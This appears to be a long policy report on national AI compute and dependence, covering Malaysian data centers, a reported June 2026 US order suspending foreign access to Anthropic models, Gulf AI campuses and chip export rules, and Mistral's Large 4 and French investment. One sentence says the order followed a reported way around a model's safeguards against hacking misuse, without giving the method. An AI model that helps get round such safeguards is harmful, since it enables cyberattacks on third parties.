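Running a data center benefits the local economy more. AMRO estimates that about 70% of the value added from operating costs stays in Malaysia, mainly as rent and payments for electricity and water. But most data centers create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs on site. At that rate, the 19 operating in Johor would employ 570 to 950 people, although large campuses may need more. Outside maintenance and repair companies employ additional people.

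The government also gives up tax revenue to attract these projects. A new company can receive an investment tax allowance of 60% or 100% of its capital spending. With a 60% allowance, a company that spends $1 billion on a data center can earn $600 million without paying income tax on it. A new company can instead receive a reduced tax rate of 10% or 15%.

### Power and water

Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centers could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). By December 2024, companies had applied for more than 11,000 megawatts of power for data centers, equal to about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. Many of these data centers may never open. Johor rejected about 30% of the data center applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because the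 companies had not shown they would use resources sustainably.

Water has caused more public conflict. Johor officials said in November 2026 that the state's 19 operating data centers had approval for 21.3 million liters of treated water a day, 1.05% of the state's output, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026). The companies had asked for 73.1 million liters. The 1.05% figure is an approved limit, although EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) presents it as actual use.

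AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of capacity needs about 4.2 million liters a day. For the 1,110 megawatts in Cushman & Wakefield's count, that would be:

11.1 × 4.2 ≈ 47 million liters

This is more than twice the approved amount. Some sites may not be full yet, and others use little treated water. The Chinese operator ZDATA, for example, says it cools its data center entirely with treated wastewater. If Johor's data centers reached JLL's figure of 7,000 megawatts and used water at AMRO's rate, they would need about 290 million liters a day, or 14% of the state's current water output. The 1.05% is therefore a poor guide to what the announced projects would use.

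Johor officials blame drought for falling reservoir levels, but they have also tightened the rules on data centers' water use. In late 2025 the state banned the most water-intensive types of data center, and it now tells operators that need more cooling water to find sources other than the public supply. In 2026, residents of southern Johor held the country's first protests against a data center complex.

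### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

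| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 25 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | About 100 American organizations |
| From July 1 | Customers worldwide | Some American organizations, with wider access under discussion |

Most people abroad lost only Fable 5, since Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. But a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Union sought access to the models through the White House instead of Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026).

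The government acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose them, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

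Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, argues that it was not aimed at Europe. The government reportedly wanted the models offline for everyone, but the only legal tool it had ready was export control law, which applies to foreigners. This account is convincing for the first two weeks but less so for the last five days, when about 100 American organizations could use Mythos 5 and no foreign ones could. Christakis also accepts that the dependence is real, whatever the government intended.

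Even if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 on chips in Johor, the order would have barred a Malaysian engineer from using the model, because the restriction depended on the user's nationality, not the server's location.

### What "sovereign cloud" products change

American companies sell "sovereign" products to governments that worry about such dependence. Stanford HAI divides the hyperscalers' versions into three types.

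| Type | Who runs it | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud with extra controls | The American company | Data stay in the country, and the customer can hold the encryption keys | The operator is still subject to American law |
| Partner-run cloud | A local company using American technology | American authorities have a weaker legal route to the data | The technology is still American |
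| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | The system can keep running if outside connections fail | Replacement chips and updates still come from abroad |

Encryption protects stored data because Microsoft cannot read the files without the customer's key. Data are harder to protect while an AI model is using them, because the chips normally have to work on unencrypted data. Confidential computing addresses this by isolating the work in a protected part of the processor. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. Stanford HAI interprets this promise as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American law.

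In France, the defense company Thales is the majority owner of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its other systems and has staff based in the EU, but Amazon still owns it, so the legal protection is narrower. In Malaysia, the local company DNeX operates a disconnected cloud with Google's technology.

Nvidia sells complete AI data centers, often to national telephone companies, and has led or supported such projects in 25 countries. When a domestic company operates the site, one fewer foreign government has a claim on it. But the buyer becomes more dependent on Nvidia, because switching to another company's chips can require rewriting much of the buyer's software.

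These products help most against foreign demands for data. None of them would have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order covered foreigners' access regardless of how they connected. They also can't prevent a supplier from changing its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate data center project in the United Kingdom.

### The case for managed dependence

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings report, advises governments to spread their dependence over several partners, which it calls "managed interdependence." A government first lists what it depends on at each stage and decides which weaknesses it can realistically fix. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, which all benefit when countries keep buying from abroad, donate to Brookings. The report says donations did not influence its findings. The supply chain for AI chips supports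 its claim that almost no country can supply every part of AI itself, since even the United States relies on Taiwan.

Using several suppliers is a weaker safeguard when they all depend on the same government's permission. Johor has American, Chinese, Japanese and Singaporean operators, which protects it if one of them leaves but does little against American chip controls. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project outside the United States that disclosed its GPUs. The best closed models are also American, so a customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still depend on the US government's permission.

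Managed dependence is still a better policy than self-sufficiency for a country like Malaysia, but it should include a fallback that no foreign government can switch off. Malaysia could keep an open-weight model on chips that a domestic company owns and runs. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 35 H100s, a tiny fraction of the computing capacity at the Nusajaya campus. Serving hospitals and ministries would take many more chips, and the model would be some months behind the frontier, but it would keep working through a cutoff like the one in June.

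## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2034. Very little of this was running in late 2026. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi were still due by the end of the year, and Humain probably had less than 100 megawatts in operation. Both countries rely on American chips, and the models they have built are well behind the frontier.

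### Stargate UAE

The Emirati AI company G42 leads the Abu Dhabi project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. The project became public in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the 1-gigawatt first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus, with American partners helping to build and invest in it.

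That first phase, Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. According to OpenAI's announcement, G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will run it. Khazna, a data center developer that G42 backs, is responsible for the buildings.

By mid-November 2026, no one had confirmed that any of it was running. Khazna said in September that the first 200 megawatts were on track for the fourth quarter (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). On November 17, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as due in 2026. Satellite images show construction continuing.

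The chips arrived more slowly than the 2025 announcements implied. G42 had sought 100,000 a year. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, as Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, explains. If a GB300 is about as fast as the average chip at Colossus 2, each company's allowance amounts to:

35,000 × 2.5 ≈ 88,000 H100e

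This is about 8% of the compute at Colossus 2. The chips would fill at most half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, which could hold roughly 70,000 to 90,000 of them, depending on whether the 200 megawatts include cooling. Only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

Microsoft's AI compute in the Emirates is better documented. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there and licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's speed, so Microsoft had roughly 7,000 H100 equivalents installed and another 19,000 licensed.

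### Who may receive chips in the Emirates

It is not clear who will own the chips at Stargate UAE, but American export rules specify who may receive them without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on July 10. The rule keeps the license requirement for advanced AI chips but exempts shipments whose final recipient and end users are all on an approved list.

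| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No license needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| All other companies, including state-owned ones | License needed |

G42's approval under the rule lasts less than nine months, so Just Security overstates G42's case when it describes the rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the deadline, they must apply to stay on the list. The exemption also leaves in place separate rules on prohibited users and uses.

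Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If that happens, the Emirates will have easier access to chips but less control over the company that handles them. The data centers would still be on Emirati territory, but their main local operator would also be subject to American law.

The planned users include American companies and Emiratis. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI has not published how much of the capacity it will reserve for Emirati users.

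### Humain's chip purchases

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain together with the oil company Aramco, which has a 49% stake according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain buys from several American chip designers but still needs US licenses for advanced chips, because the July rule covered only the Emirates.

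In 2025, Humain said it would acquire up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. In November, the US government approved 35,000, about 6% of that number. Some arrived in December, and Humain now rents out Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips through its own cloud. It plans to expand this service to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. The Saudi commerce ministry is one of the customers.

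The company also had chips from two other designers by late 2026:

- **Qualcomm.** In February 2026, Humain received racks for a first phase of 1,024 inference chips, with Adobe as the first customer, as reported by Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center*.
- **AMD.** AMD (2026) announced in August that its MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers. Humain's chief executive expected to deploy 13,000 AMD chips during the year, according to MENA Startup Digest's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN Bring Largest AMD Inference Cluster Outside US Online*.

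In October 2026, Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that deployment would start in the fourth quarter and continue in 2027. Fifty megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The remaining 34 megawatts may include many of the same chips as the 35 megawatts planned for Humain's own cloud, since the two figures are so close.

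Humain's first data centers are behind schedule. In August 2025, its chief executive expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain to launch data centers with US chips* (2025). In October 2026, Humain was still seeking a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). This may not be the Riyadh site from the earlier plan, but the chips known to be running by then needed far less than the combined 200 megawatts planned for the two original sites.

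### Planned and installed capacity

The rows below overlap, so adding them together would count some projects twice. For example, the campus total includes Stargate UAE, and Humain's overall target probably includes most of its individual projects.

| Project | Planned capacity | Installed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 MW | None confirmed |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | None confirmed |
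| Humain, all sites | 1,900 MW by 2030 and 6,600 MW by 2034 | Probably under 100 MW |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | About 35 MW by mid-2027 | Running, size not published |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1,000 MW by 2030 | Running, probably about 30 MW |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | None confirmed |
| Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon | 1,500 MW | None; first 100 MW under construction |

The estimate for Humain starts with its 13,000 AMD chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including the rest of the data center, they would need 26 megawatts. Even if the Nvidia cloud had already reached 35 megawatts, the total would be only about 60 megawatts, or 3% of the 2030 target. With AMD's chips at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 and the Nvidia cloud at Colossus 2's ratio, Humain's compute would be:

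(13,000 × 2.5) + (35 × 1,180) ≈ 74,000 H100e

That is about an eighth of the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia. This comparison leaves out the Qualcomm chips, but there are too few of them to change the result much.

Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports official data showing that Saudi Arabia's data center capacity grew from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 megawatts in early 2026. That total covers all kinds of data centers, so most of it cannot be Humain's AI capacity.

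Some of the money is going into grid connections before chips. In November 2026, a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of GPUs and up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much power. At Epoch AI's general figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, equipping 25 megawatts would cost $650 million, so the GPU loan would cover less than half.

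Two other projects have moved beyond announcements. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on the Red Sea coast, and MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) says that Humain has chosen a contractor for its planned 6-gigawatt campus. But choosing a contractor for roads and power lines comes long before installing chips. Rankings that put these countries near the top for AI compute have counted such plans as if they were already running.

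### What each side gives

The Gulf states offer American companies power, land and money. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, a Morgan Stanley analyst said the region's attractions before the war were readily available power and capital, government support and close ties to the United States. Just Security cites an economic model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the Emirates, compared with two years in the United States.

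Electricity is plentiful in the Emirates, but the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This implies that the country now uses about 20 gigawatts. The government would therefore need to add a lot of generating capacity for a campus that serves many customers abroad.

In return for chips, the Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). DW cites a report that the country had already cut all AI ties with China in 2023.

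The investment promise is potentially very large. The White House said in May 2025 that the Emirates would build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At Epoch AI's general cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, matching a 5-gigawatt campus would cost:

5 × $38 billion = $190 billion

For comparison, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. Some of MGX's money is going outside the United States, including to a data center in France. Matching investment also adds less to American compute if the money goes to projects that other investors would have financed anyway.

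The security conditions were stricter in 2025 than in 2026. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the first licenses and reportedly withheld the licenses until the Emirates made progress on their investment pledges. Companies on the July 2026 list no longer need those licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the country's status as a major defense partner, its support in the war against Iran and its commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology.

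### American arguments about Gulf sites

The strategic case for selling chips to the Gulf is that its governments will build AI data centers with or without American chips, and the United States gains influence if those sites use American technology. Soliman describes the sales as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy." An Emirati government that depends on Nvidia for its next generation of chips has a reason to keep its promises about China. The matching investments would also bring some Gulf money into American data centers.

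Just Security argues against the July rule, saying that it gave up control over compute without getting new Emirati security commitments, and that China could gain access to American chips by renting them in the Gulf. The earlier licenses had limited such remote access. Model weights could also be harder to protect from theft, because American officials now have less information about what happens at the sites.

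The concern about Chinese customers has been less serious since the November 2026 BIS rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Because the Emirati exemption doesn't override rules on end use, that rule probably applies in Abu Dhabi too. Its effect depends largely on whether operators find out who really owns their customers. This should be easier to check at a site that OpenAI and Oracle run than at one where G42 sells computing to many smaller companies.

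Critics also question how the United States made its decisions. Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, before the United States granted the November 2025 licenses. This sequence makes the policy more vulnerable if Congress or the White House changes hands, although it does not prove that the purchase influenced the licenses.

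Once a large site exists, the host country and the United States can each influence the other. The United States can refuse to send new chips, but it cannot easily take back the ones already there, and American companies that rely on the site would want to keep relations friendly. Stargate UAE alone is too small to create much dependence. With the same computing capacity per watt as Colossus 2, its 1 gigawatt would support about 1.2 million H100e, less than 3% of the roughly 44 million that the world had in July 2026.

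Gulf sites are therefore better suited to serving users in the region than to training frontier models. An operator that loses an inference site can send requests elsewhere, though service will be slower or more limited. Losing a site during a large training run would be worse, especially if other sites were already full, and the war has made this difference more important.

### Damage from the 2026 war

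The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. In early March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Egypt Independent reports that Amazon had further disruptions in Bahrain later that month. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles.

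Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Just Security says the company's servers in Bahrain and the Emirates had been offline since March, but this may overstate the outage, because Amazon told customers in a notice to avoid only the affected parts of its network. Amazon has not published how much computing capacity it lost or whether the damaged buildings held AI chips.

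The confirmed damage was to Amazon's sites, not to Stargate UAE or Humain's data centers. But in April, Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video with a map that appeared to show its location. People familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

The government may change the campus because of these threats. Four people familiar with the plans said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. Officials are considering underground buildings, air defenses and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase is likely to continue with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

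Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but less suitable for very large training runs. Inference would suffer much less.

### Shipping, costs and investment

Just Security reports that the war has disrupted ports and delayed deliveries of construction materials. Chips usually travel by air, but steel, transformers and cooling equipment are much heavier and mostly come by sea. Ships can reach Oxagon, on the Red Sea, without passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Persian Gulf, so Oxagon's supply route is less exposed to Iran than Abu Dhabi's.

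Energy has also become less predictable. The Next Web reported that consumer gas prices in the Emirates rose 30% in April, although that doesn't show what data centers pay for electricity.

The longer-term effects are still forecasts. In April, Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the global build-out. Just Security modeled a single data center in the Emirates, assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance equal to 0.5% of capital spending. In that case, returns would probably fall below those in the United States.

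Epoch AI's general costs give a rough idea of the sums for a 1-gigawatt site. About $12 billion of the $38 billion is not for servers or networks:

Extra construction cost: 10% × $12 billion = $1.2 billion

Insurance: 0.5% × $38 billion = $0.19 billion a year

Over five years, these would add a little over $2 billion, or about 6% of the original cost. The delay may matter more, because it would raise the average building time from 22 months to 28, making the Emirates several months slower than the United States instead of slightly faster. A company that sells protection against attacks estimates that such protection could add another 5% to 7% to construction costs.

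Investors disagree about how serious the risk is. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, argues against moving AI work out of the region. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* goes further, concluding that Iran failed to make global investors nervous. But an adviser to data center operators told Fattah and colleagues that international investors were split, with some continuing almost as before and others waiting. Local investors had not changed their plans.

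MGX's $49 billion fund is weak evidence of confidence in the Gulf, because it can invest in AI anywhere. Amazon's plans are more relevant. In late August or early September, after the attacks on its sites, Amazon said it would make up to 50 megawatts available in a new Saudi AI zone by 2028. The commitment is small by Amazon's standards, but it suggests the company has not given up on the region.

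Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors. Fortune links the search to the Saudi government's efforts to restrain public spending, so the war is not the only reason for it. The war may also make the money harder to raise.

### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The Emirates came closest to the frontier before they had many AI chips of their own. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model led Hugging Face's ranking of open-weight base models at the time, and the company judged it to be between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models were then about ten and six months old, respectively, so Falcon was six to ten months behind the frontier.

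The institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

This was a little under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. The Oxford census of October 2023 found no A100s in any cloud region in the Emirates, so the chips were almost certainly abroad. The country therefore had the money and skilled researchers to produce its best-known model without local compute.

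Later models have been smaller or further behind:

| Model | Country | Released | A leading model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE | September 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | UAE | May 2025 | o3 |
| ALLaM 34B | Saudi Arabia | August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| K2 Think | UAE | September 2025 | GPT-5 |
| K2-V2 | UAE | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |

The K2 models come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university and G42 said K2 Think was competitive with much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some test problems had appeared in its training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. K2 Think was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, two years after the Emirates reportedly cut AI ties with China.

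K2-V2 is more independent, because the university trained all 70 billion parameters from scratch. Its developers said it approached the performance of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model about seven months older. K2-V2 was probably about a year or more behind the American frontier, since the best Chinese models also trailed it. In January 2026 the university used K2-V2 as the base for K2 Think V2, so the series no longer depends on a Chinese model.

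Saudi Arabia's main model is ALLaM, which Humain uses in an Arabic chatbot. Humain called ALLaM the most advanced "Arabic-first" model, a much narrower claim than being at the frontier. A model that understands Arabic dialects could be more useful to many Saudis than a slightly more capable one that does not, but DW reports that Arabic models in general still have quality problems.

Stanford HAI credits neither country with a notable model in 2025, and no Emirati or Saudi model was among the top six in Artificial Analysis's October 2026 ranking.

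### Has hosting compute led to domestic models?

So far, hosting large amounts of AI compute has not led either country to build frontier models, though Stargate UAE has barely had time to affect model development. K2-V2 took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Running at 30% of their 16-bit speed, 35,000 of the GB300 chips that Washington has already licensed could do that in about two days. A run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, would take them a little over seven months.

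Thirty-five thousand chips are therefore too few to compete at the frontier, especially since developers also need chips for experiments, but they are enough to train models much larger than K2-V2. If G42 or Humain receives its full allowance and still builds only small models, a lack of chips will not be the main reason.

The Emirates may have a greater shortage of skilled workers than of chips. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI specialists studied there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. Recruiting most researchers from abroad can help a country build a team quickly, but those researchers can leave just as quickly if there is a war.

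Neither government seems to be relying on frontier models of its own. Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over training new models before the war, and G42's recent work includes banking tools for the Spanish bank Santander. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42 sees AI services as a possible export. The UAE could earn money from such exports by running American models in Abu Dhabi, but it would then depend on the United States for both chips and models.

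## France and the European Union

France has the most capable AI model from outside the United States and China, Mistral Large 4, though it is still well behind the American and Chinese leaders. Mistral trained it on a cluster with about 1% of the power of Colossus 2. France also has plans for several gigawatts of AI data centers. Of the gigawatt-scale campuses that investors promised in February 2025, the best known is due to open in 2028 and another has lost its developer.

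### Mistral's route to a trillion parameters

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The company released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, that September. It had no data center of its own, so it used chips from the American cloud company CoreWeave and time on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy.

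By late 2025 Mistral had trained Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It released a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and the open weights on October 29. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, gives 3,800 chips.

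A Mistral executive told Nolan that the cluster was in France and had 10 megawatts. That fits the number of chips, since 4,000 would need about 8.6 megawatts at Colossus 2's power per chip. If they ran at 30% of their 16-bit speed for two months, the training compute was:

4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.30 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations

This is about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier, and about two-thirds of the estimate for Kimi K3. Mistral's final training run was therefore not much smaller than that of a leading Chinese developer.

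### How Large 4 ranks

| Model | Country | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Large 4 scores less than half as high as the leading model and 10 points below Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The score for Large 4 comes from Maier, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

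Some reports give Large 4 a score of 38, but that is the preview's score on an older version of the index. On that index version, the preview scored one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Downing (2026) found in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that open-weight models from four Chinese companies beat it.

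Mistral does better on coding, the ability it emphasized after the preview. When it released the weights of Large 4, Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding, citing a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line agents, against 40% for GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis had already measured 67% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same test, but Moonshot did not release that model's weights until six days after Mistral's release, so Mistral could leave it out of the comparison.

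Mistral's lead on another coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, is also doubtful. Mistral's chart shows 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but Artificial Analysis measured 28% for DeepSeek's October version at its highest setting. Differences in versions and settings probably explain the gap between the two DeepSeek scores, but a 0.4-point lead is too small to be reliable when such differences matter this much.

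The model also has strong cybersecurity results, but Maier points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one of the tests because they refuse the task. A company checking its own software for weaknesses may reasonably prefer a model that agrees to help, but that test is weak evidence of which model is more skilled.

Cost is another weakness. Artificial Analysis found that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) calls the cost of inference the model's biggest flaw. The released version uses fewer tokens, which should narrow the difference.

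### Who pays for Mistral

| Date | Funding | Amount | Lead investor or lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seed round | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | Series A | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) |
| June 2024 | Series B | €600 million | General Catalyst (United States) |
| September 2025 | Series C | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
| March 2026 | Loan for chips | €722 million | Seven banks, mostly French |
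| September 2026 | Series D | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) |

American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and industrial companies led the next two. ASML provided €1.3 billion of the Series C, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. Public investors have had a smaller role. The European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led the Series D, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). The French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and Nvidia also took part, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

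The Series D was the largest equity round that a European technology company had ever raised. It was worth about $3.4 billion at the exchange rate of the March loan, or 7% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Mistral therefore also sells computing power. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity for training and inference (ServerNews, *Microsoft и Mistral обменяются моделями и ИИ-инфраструктурой в Европе*, 2026). La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) puts the deal at several billion dollars. In August, five European buyers committed to multi-year units of compute that Mistral had not yet built, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026). The buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA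 CGM and the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts.

These contracts are meant to support up to 1 gigawatt of capacity in Europe by 2030, the date given in ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026). At Epoch AI's general cost per gigawatt, that would cost $38 billion, about 11 times the Series D. Mistral will have to borrow most of that or find partners, and lenders are more likely to agree if customers have already signed contracts.

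### What became of the €109 billion

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. Three investors accounted for up to €80 billion of it: the United Arab Emirates with €30 to €50 billion, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield with €20 billion, and Fluidstack, a cloud company then based in Britain, with €10 billion. These were statements of intent to invest over several years, and most of the money was for data centers.

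| Site | Planned power | Main companies | Planned opening | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris | 44 MW | Mistral and Eclairion | In stages | Mistral secured a loan for the chips in March 2026 |
| Fouju, southeast of Paris | 1,400 MW | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia | 2028 | Construction due to start in the second half of 2026 |
| Cambrai, northern France | Up to 1,000 MW | Brookfield and its subsidiary Data4 | By 2030, the date for Brookfield's whole pledge | Announced |
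| Le Bosquel, northern France | 1,000 MW | Fluidstack | 2026 | Fluidstack reportedly withdrew in March 2026 |

**Bruyères-le-Châtel** is the smallest of the four and the furthest along. Eclairion, a French company, built the data center, and Mistral borrowed $830 million to fill it with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, as Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*, reports. That is about $60,000 per chip, close to what Epoch AI's general costs would predict. The chips would provide:

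13,800 × 2.5 ≈ 35,000 H100e

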